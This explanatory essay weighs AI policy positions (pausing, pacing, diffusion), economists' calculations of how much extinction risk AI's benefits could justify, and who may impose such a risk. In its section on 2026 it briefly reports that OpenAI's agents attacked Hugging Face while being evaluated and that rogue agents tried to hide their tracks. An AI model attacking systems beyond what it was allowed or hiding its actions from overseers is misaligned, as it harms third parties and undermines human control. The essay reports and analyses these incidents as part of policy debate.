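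Amodei replies, in effect, that developers can learn to see what lies ahead by studying today's models. He also believes that a careful company in the lead can improve the whole industry. For example, when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which often then take more interest in the practice. He admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, who considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", thinks the benefits don't justify the added speed.

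Lifland also wants to stop, but his reasons are closer to Amodei's. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as he could without losing to China. Like Amodei, he would accept some danger from AI to avoid a Chinese victory. They disagree mainly about how long alignment will take and whether China might agree to a deal.

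Häggström's objection is more clearly about values. Anthropic will not adopt the 60-to-90-day wait until its competitors do, but Häggström believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He argued earlier in the year that building superintelligence would also require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. If Amodei proved that his plan was safer than stopping alone, he would answer the charge of recklessness but would still lack that consent.

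## The case for gradual diffusion and resilience

Supporters of a halt, a race or pacing all want to control who develops AI or how fast. Supporters of diffusion think most of the benefits and dangers come later, when people use AI. They would let it spread and would concentrate on defenses against particular harms, such as hacking and biological attacks.

### The forecast behind the plan

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into products, and changing how people and organizations work. The last step is slow, and it is the only one that transforms an economy. Electricity, for example, hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned whole factories around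 the production line.

Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill. The health software company Epic built a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool's inputs included whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it had relied partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to stay slow in high-stakes work because such errors are hard to catch.

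Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. But they distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and they believe people can decide how much power to give AI. Organizations usually try a system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that this would hold even if AI began improving itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system.

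Advocates of gradual diffusion also expect defenses to keep up with attacks, if people build them in the right places. An AI model writing a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a marketing campaign from a fraud, but email filters and browser warnings can stop the fraud when it reaches the recipient. Companies can use AI to find holes in their own software before attackers do. If developers made their models useless for this work, defenders would lose the tool, while determined attackers could still build their own.

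### The values behind the plan

A person could accept this whole forecast and still want strict central control as a precaution. Diffusionists object because they distrust concentrated power and want many people to be able to try things independently.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, shares these values but not the forecast. She accepts that superhuman AI could leave everyone dead or powerless, a danger Narayanan and Kapoor consider highly speculative. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (Toner, 2025), she borrows a distinction from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Dynamists want "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition", while stasists want someone to plan the world and keep it under control.

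Toner sees stasism in several ideas popular among AI safety advocates, including licenses for training frontier models and the assumption that having fewer leading AI projects is better. She would not call it a success if people prevented an AI catastrophe by massively concentrating power, or if AIs ran an inventive economy that left humans powerless. She admits that she doesn't really have a solution, but she favors transparency, outside audits and open models, which anyone can download and modify, with some precautions before developers release frontier models this way.

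Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has a more definite program, which he calls d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration." He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. In *d/acc* (2025), he imagines a pandemic in 2042. Pocket devices detect the virus in the air, filters clean indoor air, and medical facilities anywhere can make a vaccine from open-source instructions. About 60% of people wear a mask when their device beeps and stay home when they test positive, and the disease is gone within two months.

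Buterin favors such technologies because they work even if bad people are in charge. He thinks free societies do best when defense is easy, and that people tend to be ruled by the strongest when attack is easy. He also objects to slowing technology in general, because growth has greatly benefited people and whoever cheats on an agreement to slow down gets ahead.

Narayanan and Kapoor's guiding principle is resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm. Governments would fund early warning systems, require companies to report incidents, and protect whistleblowers, so that people could notice and correct mistakes. These measures matter most when nobody can predict what will go wrong. For example, many people expected AI to manipulate elections, but few foresaw that flattering chatbots would contribute to users' delusions.

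Reversibility is also part of this case. In *Who Can Say No?*, McKee (2026) argues that people control an AI system only if someone can spot serious trouble, object to a decision, shut the system down and undo the result. On this view, a risky decision is easier to accept if someone can still undo it.

### Why they reject a policy based on expected value

An expected-value calculation needs a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone has a usable one for extinction by AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from the many past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules. Extinction by AI has no similar past cases and no precise model, and forecasters' estimates of its probability often differ by orders of magnitude.

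They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The 2% reflected their uncertainty about its path, which further measurements resolved. A 10% risk of nuclear war, by contrast, depends mostly on events that nobody can yet know. If misalignment is like the asteroid, governments should make finding out more a high priority.

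The asteroid comparison is reassuring only if AI developers can find out in time whether a system is controllable. Astronomers had seven years to measure the asteroid's path, but developers might learn that a system is uncontrollable only by losing control of it.

The other half of the calculation is just as uncertain. Nobody can reliably measure the benefits that a restriction would prevent, and the restriction might increase the danger. For instance, if it left only a few companies able to offer powerful AI, a flaw in one model could expose everyone who relied on it. How bad extinction would be depends on whether one counts all the people who might have lived. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't see how to quantify the harm of violating the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

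Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect experts to reach a consensus, and they think a compromise would probably fail because the two dangers require opposite measures. Governments would concentrate control over AI to guard against a rogue superintelligence, but would often make AI more widely available to guard against people who abuse it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that people with very different values could accept and that are robust, meaning they would help, or at least do no harm, if the beliefs behind them turned out to be wrong.

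### Is robustness neutral?

Some policies, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, pass the test easily because they are useful whether or not superintelligence is possible. The difficult policies are those that would help in one case and do harm in the other.

| | If people can keep control of AI | If AI could escape human control |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict powerful AI to a few developers | Needless loss of freedom, competition and benefits | Might prevent a catastrophe |
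| Spread powerful AI, including open models | Wider benefits and stronger defenses | Might make a catastrophe harder to stop |

Neither licensing nor support for open models is a robust policy. Narayanan and Kapoor still reject licensing and recommend cautiously supporting open models for now, while admitting that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. They want governments to be ready to change course, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. A legislature can repeal a licensing law, although the companies that benefit may fight to keep it.

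Their preference must therefore depend on something besides robustness. Either they think AI is very unlikely to escape control, in which case they are relying on a rough probability after all, or they consider needless coercion the worse mistake.

Suppose that restricting AI needlessly causes a loss of 1, that failing to restrict it when necessary causes a loss of L, and that restriction works. Restriction then has the lower expected loss if the probability of escape is above 1/(1 + L). This threshold is 10% if L is 9, and 0.1% if L is 999. People who refuse to estimate the probability still have to choose a policy. If they choose to spread AI, they are acting as if the probability were below the threshold set by their own values.

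The liberal principle avoids this calculation by limiting what a state may do even when coercion would reduce expected harm. But the principle is itself a value that people can dispute, so robustness is not a neutral rule, though it may be a good one. The principle protects developers from restrictions they could reasonably reject without protecting the public from risks it could reject just as reasonably. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that people can debate how much public justification matters.

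### What happened to the forecast in 2026

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. Then OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still evaluating them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This seriously weakens their original case, because slow adoption offers little protection against an AI that escapes before anyone adopts it.

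Defenses are also less certain to keep up, at least against hacking. Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, all since fixed, according to *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website. Narayanan and Kapoor hoped AI would help defenders in this way, but attackers can use the same capabilities. In August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework, as Bilge (2026) reported in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*. Kapoor and Narayanan now think AI agents could plausibly tip the balance toward attackers, and they call for urgent action.

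They are somewhat reassured that rogue agents came to public attention while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. But agents that hid better might have gone unnoticed. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

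AI development has also sped up. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much last year as they previously would have in two years. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with coding, according to the same paper. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument allows for rapid invention, since they expect adoption to set the pace of change, but faster invention still gives people less time to prepare defenses.

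Their claim about slow adoption has held up better. In a September post, Narayanan pointed out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but these companies still need human engineers and release software only moderately faster.

### Who would still choose diffusion?

Narayanan might stop regarding AI as a normal technology if it began improving itself without human involvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July conference talk, he says that the idea of AI as normal technology holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement (Narayanan, 2026). In September he wrote that people remain in control partly because research still needs them at many points, and that a fully closed loop, with no need for people, could end this. He thinks regulating such a loop would be better than limiting computing power.

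Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to prevent the same thing, so Narayanan is close to a pacing plan on this point. He could go further without giving up his liberal principle. If the evidence of danger became overwhelming, reasonable people could no longer reject it, and the state would have the justification he asks for.

If the risk were high and superintelligence perhaps five years away, Buterin would go further. He would start with legal liability, which might extend to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe, giving them a reason to secure it. If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years.

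To make this possible, industrial AI chips would need weekly approval from three major international bodies. Each approval would cover every chip in the world, so nobody could shut down a rival's computers and keep their own running. The result would be close to a worldwide halt for a year or two. Buterin would accept this despite his distrust of concentrated power, which affects how he would carry out the halt.

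Toner already takes the danger seriously, so more alarming forecasts would probably change her position less. But she does not say that she would choose extinction over central control. In a footnote about inventions that would destroy civilization unless someone imposed such control, she writes that if they exist, humanity is probably doomed anyway. She expects the outcome of many dangers to depend on how society handles them. Her answer therefore includes a forecast that society will seldom have to choose between extinction and central control.

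Others might support the same policies for different reasons. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects their premise but says their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that the West must not slow its defenses while its adversaries improve their attacks, and must keep control over the direction of AI. These are a race planner's reasons, and they would support open models only as long as those models did not help the adversaries more than the West.

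Narayanan, Kapoor, Buterin and Toner do not go so far as to say that no forecast, however well supported, could justify restricting AI development. A person would have to believe that to recommend diffusion regardless of the facts.

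## How much extinction risk the benefits could justify

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can usefully weigh the benefits of AI against a probability of extinction. Some economists avoid having to estimate that probability by calculating the highest extinction risk the benefits could justify. If success is worth V times as much as ordinary life, this cutoff is 1 − 1/V. They work out V from assumptions about growth, lifespans and the value of extra income, and their cutoffs range from about 0.001% to more than 90%.

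### Running a dangerous machine

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People can run it for as long as they like, then switch it off and keep the income they have gained. Jones says the risk figures are "completely made up" and only illustrate the tradeoff.

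Running the machine for another year raises consumption by a fraction g in all later years, but adds a probability δ of losing those years. People should therefore keep running it until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption, which is 10 in this example. Economists typically value the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left at roughly $10 million, or about $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person in the United States is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is now worth about six years of consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from each further increase in income.

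The value of a year of life rises with consumption, at a rate that depends on the curvature of utility. In the model, people stop accepting the risk of extinction once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. With a curvature of 1 (log utility), consumption must grow 55-fold to reach that point, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. With a curvature of 2, consumption only has to grow by 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4%.

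A modest change in the facts can matter more than this difference in values. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people with either curvature would switch the machine off at once.

Income can also lead people with the same values to different choices, even when they agree on both the risk and the curvature. Jones points out that poorer people have more to gain from growth and would accept larger gambles. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption. At a yearly risk of 2%, that person would run the machine for about five years, while the average American would not run it at all.

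### A gamble people can take only once

People may not be able to use superintelligence for a few years and then switch it off. Jones therefore considers a second model, in which AI either kills everyone as soon as people adopt it or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. In this model, V is the value of the future if AI succeeds divided by its value without AI.

With a curvature of 2, success adds little. On Jones's scale, death scores 0, an average American life today scores 6 a year, and even infinite consumption would raise that only to 7. Ordinary growth would eventually provide most of that gain anyway. The total over all future years, with later years counting for less, is 325 without AI, 341.7 with 10% growth, and 350 with infinite consumption from the start. The highest extinction risk that the benefits could justify is therefore 4.9% for 10% growth and 7.1% for infinite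 consumption.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If the curvature is 1 or less, the score has no upper limit, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing.

The last column of the table assumes that AI also cuts each person's yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones describes this benefit as "in the same units" as extinction risk, because both change people's chances of being alive. Extra income improves each year of life by less and less as people get richer, but extra years don't lose value in this way. If AI doubled everyone's lifespan and changed nothing else, someone who cared only about the total number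 of years lived would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%.

At curvatures of 2 and 3, Jones's cutoffs are below 50% because he gives later years less weight, but longer life still accounts for most of the benefit. At a curvature of 2, halving mortality would justify an extinction risk of about 26% even if growth stayed at 2%. Raising growth to 10% would add only three percentage points to that cutoff.

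Jones's model helps show what could justify Yoshua Bengio's refusal to accept even a 1% risk. If AI brought only faster growth, a curvature of about 4 would put the cutoff at 1%. But if AI also halved mortality, no curvature would bring the cutoff below 25% on Jones's other assumptions. Someone who expected AI to halve mortality and still refused a 1% risk would need another reason, such as concern for future generations or the belief that nobody may impose the gamble on others.

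The cutoff can also depend heavily on a forecast about medicine. Jones assumes that people cannot have the longer lives without the dangerous AI, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that biomedical research and narrow AI could keep producing cures during a halt. If those cures halved mortality too, the cutoff at a curvature of 2 would fall from 29% to about 4%.

### Why another model accepts almost no risk

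The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2026) reach much lower cutoffs in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They ask what risk of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept for an AI takeover that raised growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and they discount the future at 3% a year. The planner would accept a risk of up to 45% with a curvature of 1, 0.28% with a curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic, and about 0.001% with a curvature of 2.

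Jones's cutoff for fast growth at a curvature of 2 is more than 4,000 times higher than Growiec and Prettner's, mainly because the two papers make different assumptions about how good life already is. The difference in growth rates can't explain the gap, since Growiec and Prettner assume faster growth, which should make the gamble more attractive.

Both papers score death as zero, so each also needs a level of consumption above which life is better than death. Jones chooses this level so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption, in line with the usual estimates. Growiec and Prettner set it at subsistence, the level below which a person dies, and measure consumption in multiples of subsistence. They say they start from today's consumption but do not say what multiple of subsistence that is.

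Working backward from their cutoffs gives a starting consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence at all three curvatures. At a curvature of 2, life today then scores 0.99998 out of a possible 1, so there is almost nothing to gain. The same starting point determines how much a year of life is worth:

| Curvature (θ) | Growiec and Prettner's cutoff | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Cutoff if a year of life were worth 6 |
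|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

The last column keeps Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates but uses Jones's value for a year of life. This raises the cutoff at a curvature of 2 to 8%, somewhat above Jones's 4.9%. Putting Growiec and Prettner's value of life into Jones's model reduces his cutoff from 4.9% to about 0.0007%.

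The figure of 47,000 is hard to defend. American consumption is about $40,000 a year, so Growiec and Prettner may have entered consumption in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year. If subsistence cost $1,000 a year, their cutoff at a curvature of 2 would be a thousand times higher, about 1.2%. The 47,000 figure also implies that a year of an American's life is worth about $2 billion, which is implausibly high, since people who valued their lives that much would hardly ever drive.

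Jones's calibration has the opposite problem. With a curvature of 2, it makes life worth nothing to anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. With a curvature of 3, the threshold is about $11,000. Jones notes that living standards in the least developed countries are about a fiftieth of the American level, and people there plainly want to go on living.

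With log utility, the two papers are much closer. Jones's scale then reaches zero at about $100 a year, so it can fit both how Americans value their lives and the fact that very poor people value theirs. With a curvature of 2 at every income, no zero point fits both. Economists could let curvature vary with income, but the cutoff depends on the curvature at incomes far above any that people have experienced, so they would have to decide what it is there.

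### How much of risk tolerance is a value?

Most of the gap between the two papers at a curvature of 2 comes from a modeling choice: where each model sets its zero point. Someone with a cutoff of 4.9% may therefore feel the same way about both money and death as someone with a cutoff of 0.001%, despite appearing far more tolerant of risk.

Curvature is only partly a value judgment, because economists estimate it from people's behavior, including how they save and respond to financial risks. Growiec and Prettner say most estimates are above 1. But they warn that people's wish to spread consumption evenly over time may not reveal how much extinction risk humanity should accept, although their model uses one number for both. They add that the leaders of AI companies, who may decide whether to take that risk, are probably less averse to risk than most people.

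A planner's values more clearly affect judgments about how much success could add to a human life. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that models like Jones's, which measure success only by consumption, total utility or survival, leave unspecified much of what would make life good after advanced AI. The best possible score of 7, for example, belongs to a person who can buy anything but is otherwise much like people today. Someone who hopes for new kinds of understanding, friendship or experience might think life could become far better. If superintelligence doubled the best possible score, Jones's 4.9% cutoff would rise to about 53%. Measuring how people spend their money today could not show whether such a life would be twice as good.

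The cutoff could also change if extinction is bad in itself, beyond the individual deaths. Jones's planner regards a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, which could lower the cutoff. If extinction counted as a further loss as large as the whole value of the future without AI, his 4.9% cutoff would fall to about 2.5%. Lowering it to 0.001% this way would require a further loss thousands of times larger, which might make sense to someone thinking of all the people who could otherwise live.

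How much extinction risk the benefits could justify can also depend heavily on how much weight planners give to future people and how much longer people alive today could live. Nick Bostrom, for example, calculates that a risk as high as 97% could be justified if only the present generation counts and success would let its members live for many centuries.

### Should anyone stake everything on one bet?

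Some people object to any calculation that could recommend risking everything. In *Kelly Bets On Civilization* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a gambler who can bet double or nothing on one coin flip a day and guesses right 75% of the time. Each dollar staked returns $1.50 on average, so betting everything every day gives the highest average winnings, but also a 76% chance of losing everything within five days. Under the Kelly rule, a formula for making money grow over many bets, the gambler would stake only half of their money each time.

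Alexander concludes that nobody should bet everything at once, however good the odds. He thinks science and technology are good bets because their benefits are usually much greater than their harms and society can recover from the failures. If people tried ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well, they would probably suffer some fatal accidents but end up safe and rich. With ten technologies like AI at the same odds, they would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving, because any one failure would kill everyone.

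This example is persuasive largely because of the odds and the repetition. A single gamble at even odds leaves a 50% chance of survival, and ten gambles with a 1% risk each leave about a 90% chance. Superintelligence might be a single gamble, or each new generation of models might be another one. Either way, people need to know the size of the risk before they can judge whether the casino comparison is a good one.

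The Kelly rule also gives the same advice as maximizing expected value for a gambler with log utility of wealth, to whom losing every dollar is infinitely bad. If extinction were infinitely bad, no chance of it would be acceptable when people had a completely safe alternative. But Alexander too would accept some risk of extinction, so he needs to decide how much. He says the first vaccination carried some minute chance of creating a germ that killed everyone, and he does not think people should have refused it. He also finds the prospect of a world that never tries to create AI depressing.

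His argument is more convincing as a reason to wait, because an extinct species can't try again when the odds improve. Jones's one-time gamble leaves out the option of waiting because it compares building AI now with never building it.

Suppose the risk is 20%, curvature is 2 and success would halve mortality. On Jones's scale, success is worth 458 and never building is worth 325. Building now is worth 0.8 × 458, or 366, so it is better than never building. But if ten years of safety research would cut the risk to 5%, building then would be worth about 413, after allowing for deaths in the meantime and the lower value of later benefits. The planner should therefore wait, even though 20% is well below the 29% cutoff.

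Humanity could also die out without AI, through a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, but this risk is a better argument against giving up AI forever than against taking a decade to make it safer. Growiec and Prettner think humanity would last at least a few hundred thousand more years on average if it faced only natural dangers. They suggest that nuclear and biological weapons might shorten this to thousands or tens of thousands of years. On those rough figures, the chance of dying out from causes other than AI during a ten-year wait would be well below 1%.

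### What would bring the cutoffs closer together

Economists could remove much of the disagreement by stating the value their models imply for a year of life. Someone who favors a cutoff of 0.001% might reconsider on learning that it implies a year of life is worth $2 billion, and someone who favors Jones's calibration might reconsider on learning how many poor people's lives it implies are worthless. A model that avoided both results would probably give a cutoff between the two papers' figures at the same curvature.

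Economists could also use surveys to ask people directly about gambles with everyone's lives, instead of inferring their answers from how they save or insure themselves. They would need to ask about higher incomes and longer lives separately, and tell respondents how much to assume medicine would improve without superintelligence. People might still give different answers, but it would be clearer whether they disagreed about money, death or the future of humanity. The surveys would not settle whether a majority's answer could justify imposing the gamble on everyone else.

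An exact cutoff could matter less if other evidence showed how far people can reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project has suggested limiting the existential risk that each leading AI company may create, for example to 1% per month. The economist Li Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a 1% monthly risk adds up to about 11% over a year. A company could stay within this limit for a year and still create more than twice the total risk that is acceptable in Jones's model for fast growth at a curvature of 2.

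Whether the risk could be much lower depends on how much a month of safety research reduces it, which Gan says nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, developing AI at full speed leads to a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it. If a company first devoted all its computing power to safety research, and then kept doing more safety research as development resumed, the risk could fall to 8%. The 8% figure assumes safety research is only just productive enough for the company to meet limits on both risk and delay.

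If losing control meant extinction, a planner with a 29% cutoff would reject full speed but could accept the slower plan, while one with a 4.9% cutoff would reject both. If safety research proved productive enough to lower the risk to 1%, both could agree to build, unless they thought waiting longer would lower it further. Measuring how productive safety research is could therefore settle some disputes about plans without changing anyone's values.

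A high cutoff is also no reason to neglect safety. At a curvature of 1, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a 45% risk if the only alternative were to give up the takeover. Yet the same planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk. This is less extreme than it sounds because, with growth of 30% a year, consumption would return to today's level in about seven years. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), Jones later made a more modest estimate, that it would be worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI.

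## Who may accept a risk of extinction on everyone's behalf

Even if economists agreed that the benefits of superintelligence could justify a 5% risk of extinction, somebody would still have to decide to take the risk, and nearly everyone exposed to it would have no part in the decision. A climber may risk her own life for the view from a summit, but it doesn't follow that she may risk the lives of people who stayed at home.

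### Weighing, consent and voting

The planner in Jones's model, and in Growiec and Prettner's, adds up everyone's expected gains and losses and builds superintelligence if the gains are larger, without needing anyone's consent. Defenders of this approach can point out that not building it also harms people, such as those who die waiting for a cure.

On a rights-based view, people may not put others in danger without their consent or fair compensation. As Robert Nozick discussed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a right not to be killed does not settle how small a risk of killing someone must be to be permissible. It is also hard to compensate people who have been killed, and impossible after extinction.

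Contractualists follow T. M. Scanlon, who argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. They compare the strongest objection any one person has to a policy with the strongest objection anyone has to the alternative, so many small objections can't add up to outweigh a large one. They don't require people to actually consent to the policy.

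Others would leave the decision to a legitimate political process, such as a parliamentary vote after public debate. The people who lose the vote would then have to live with the risk.

A strict rule against endangering people without their consent would forbid driving. Britain's roads kill about 1,600 people a year, roughly one person in 40,000, and pedestrians never agreed to the danger. Parliaments allow driving anyway, and a planner would too because it is so useful. Under the more workable rule in Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger, but others may override that right if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can pass this test because pedestrians also depend on ambulances and delivery vans.

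In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick uses an invented case to ask what would be fair if someone had to choose for everyone. A virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but paralyzes one of each child's legs. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. About a thousand children would die with the second vaccine, but Frick defends choosing it because beforehand it is the better bet for every child. With real vaccines, patients or their parents can usually refuse, so consent is easier to obtain than it is for a risk of extinction.

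A contractualist who agrees with Frick could accept superintelligence on the same grounds if it were a good bet for every person alive. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery has a similar appeal, though surgeons normally operate only on patients who agree. But people differ in how much they stand to gain. Suppose, with invented figures, that success would make life twice as good for 90% of people and only 5% better for the other 10%, who are already healthy and content. If ordinary life scores 1 and extinction 0, the highest acceptable risk depends on the rule for deciding:

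| Rule | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Everyone must agree | 4.8% |
| Compare the strongest individual objections | 34% |
| Maximize the average outcome | 48% |
| Majority vote | 50% |

All four rules use the same forecasts and the same personal values, so the tenfold range comes entirely from the choice of rule. The first figure would drop to zero if one person refused at any odds, and some people would. Leben recalls in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* that in 2008 the German chemist Otto Rössler sued to stop physicists from switching on the Large Hadron Collider, in case it made a black hole that destroyed the Earth. Physicists thought this extremely unlikely, but none declared it impossible. If every objector had had a veto, the collider would never have run.

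Nuclear power is the best example of a political decision to accept risk. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into Britain's Sizewell B power station, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk for the public, experts and Parliament to respond to. According to HSE, he thought public opinion "should underlie the evaluation of risk". The neighbors of a power station can speak at an inquiry and vote, but no single neighbor has a veto.

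That justification is much weaker for superintelligence. If the US Congress approved a 5% risk of extinction, about 96% of the people at risk would live in other countries and have no vote. Häggström demands the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which would give those people a say. But no existing institution could hold such a vote, and future generations still could not take part.

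When driving, vaccines or nuclear power kill people, survivors can compensate the victims' families and change the rules. Extinction would leave no one to do either, so the fact that societies permit those smaller risks is weak evidence that anyone may impose a risk of extinction.

### The limits regulators use

In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regards a yearly risk of death as intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society. It regards a yearly risk below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable" for both groups.

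The stricter limit for the public partly reflects consent, since workers have at least taken the job and its pay. In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated a much larger difference, with people accepting voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones that bring similar benefits.

A risk between the two limits is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn by the regulator, explains how inspectors applied this test to major chemical hazards. Operators had to list further safety measures and adopt each reasonable one unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million and mentioned a suggestion that operators near the intolerable limit might have to spend up to ten times the value of the benefit. By the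 same reasoning, an AI company whose extinction risk was below a set cutoff would still have to reduce it further where reasonably practicable.

HSE's individual limits cover the risk to each person, so they can't be applied directly to extinction. Suppose each of the world's 8 billion people faced a separate 1 in 10,000 risk of death every year. About 800,000 people would die each year, and humanity would continue. If everyone faced the same 1 in 10,000 risk from a single event, most years would pass without a death, but there would be about a 1% chance of extinction within a century. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths in the first year would be the same in both cases.

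The time over which a risk is spread also matters. A person exposed every year to HSE's limit for the public would take more than 1,000 years to accumulate a 10% risk of death. A planner who takes a single 10% gamble on superintelligence accepts that much risk at once.

HSE also has a limit for accidents that kill many people, which seems closer to what is needed. It considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. In its guidance for inspectors, HSE extends this limit to other accidents by assuming that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. Applying the same rule to 8 billion deaths gives a limit of 1 in 800 billion a year. HSE never intended the rule to be extended so far, and the result is useless as a standard. If natural dangers alone would end humanity within a few hundred thousand years on average,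 as Growiec and Prettner suggest, the natural risk is already more than a million times the limit.

### Compton's limit

Scientists have set a limit on extinction risk at least once, if a later account is right. Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, physicists working on the bomb considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, discussed this with the novelist Pearl Buck for a 1959 magazine article. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton decided that the project should go ahead only if the calculated chance was below three in a million.

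Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports the same article differently, saying that Compton approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. That limit is nine times stricter than the usual figure of three in a million, but both figures come from a journalist's account 14 years after the test. The physicist Hans Bethe told Scientific American that it had never occurred to him that the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire, so the limit may not have affected the decision much.

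Compton's limit, a single three-in-a-million chance of death, is not far above the yearly risk to one person that HSE calls broadly acceptable. But the risk fell on all of the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, so it also meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives and a small chance of ending human history. Compton reportedly told Buck that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, though Germany had already surrendered by the time of the test. Few people planning to race to superintelligence today would make the equivalent choice. The public could not object to the test because the project was secret.

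### Setting limits for frontier AI

The AI Futures Project suggested capping the risk from each leading company at 1% a month, which over a year adds up to more than 1,000 times HSE's limit for the public. The project proposed this ceiling to restrain companies in an emergency, so it is little guide to what would be acceptable in calmer conditions.

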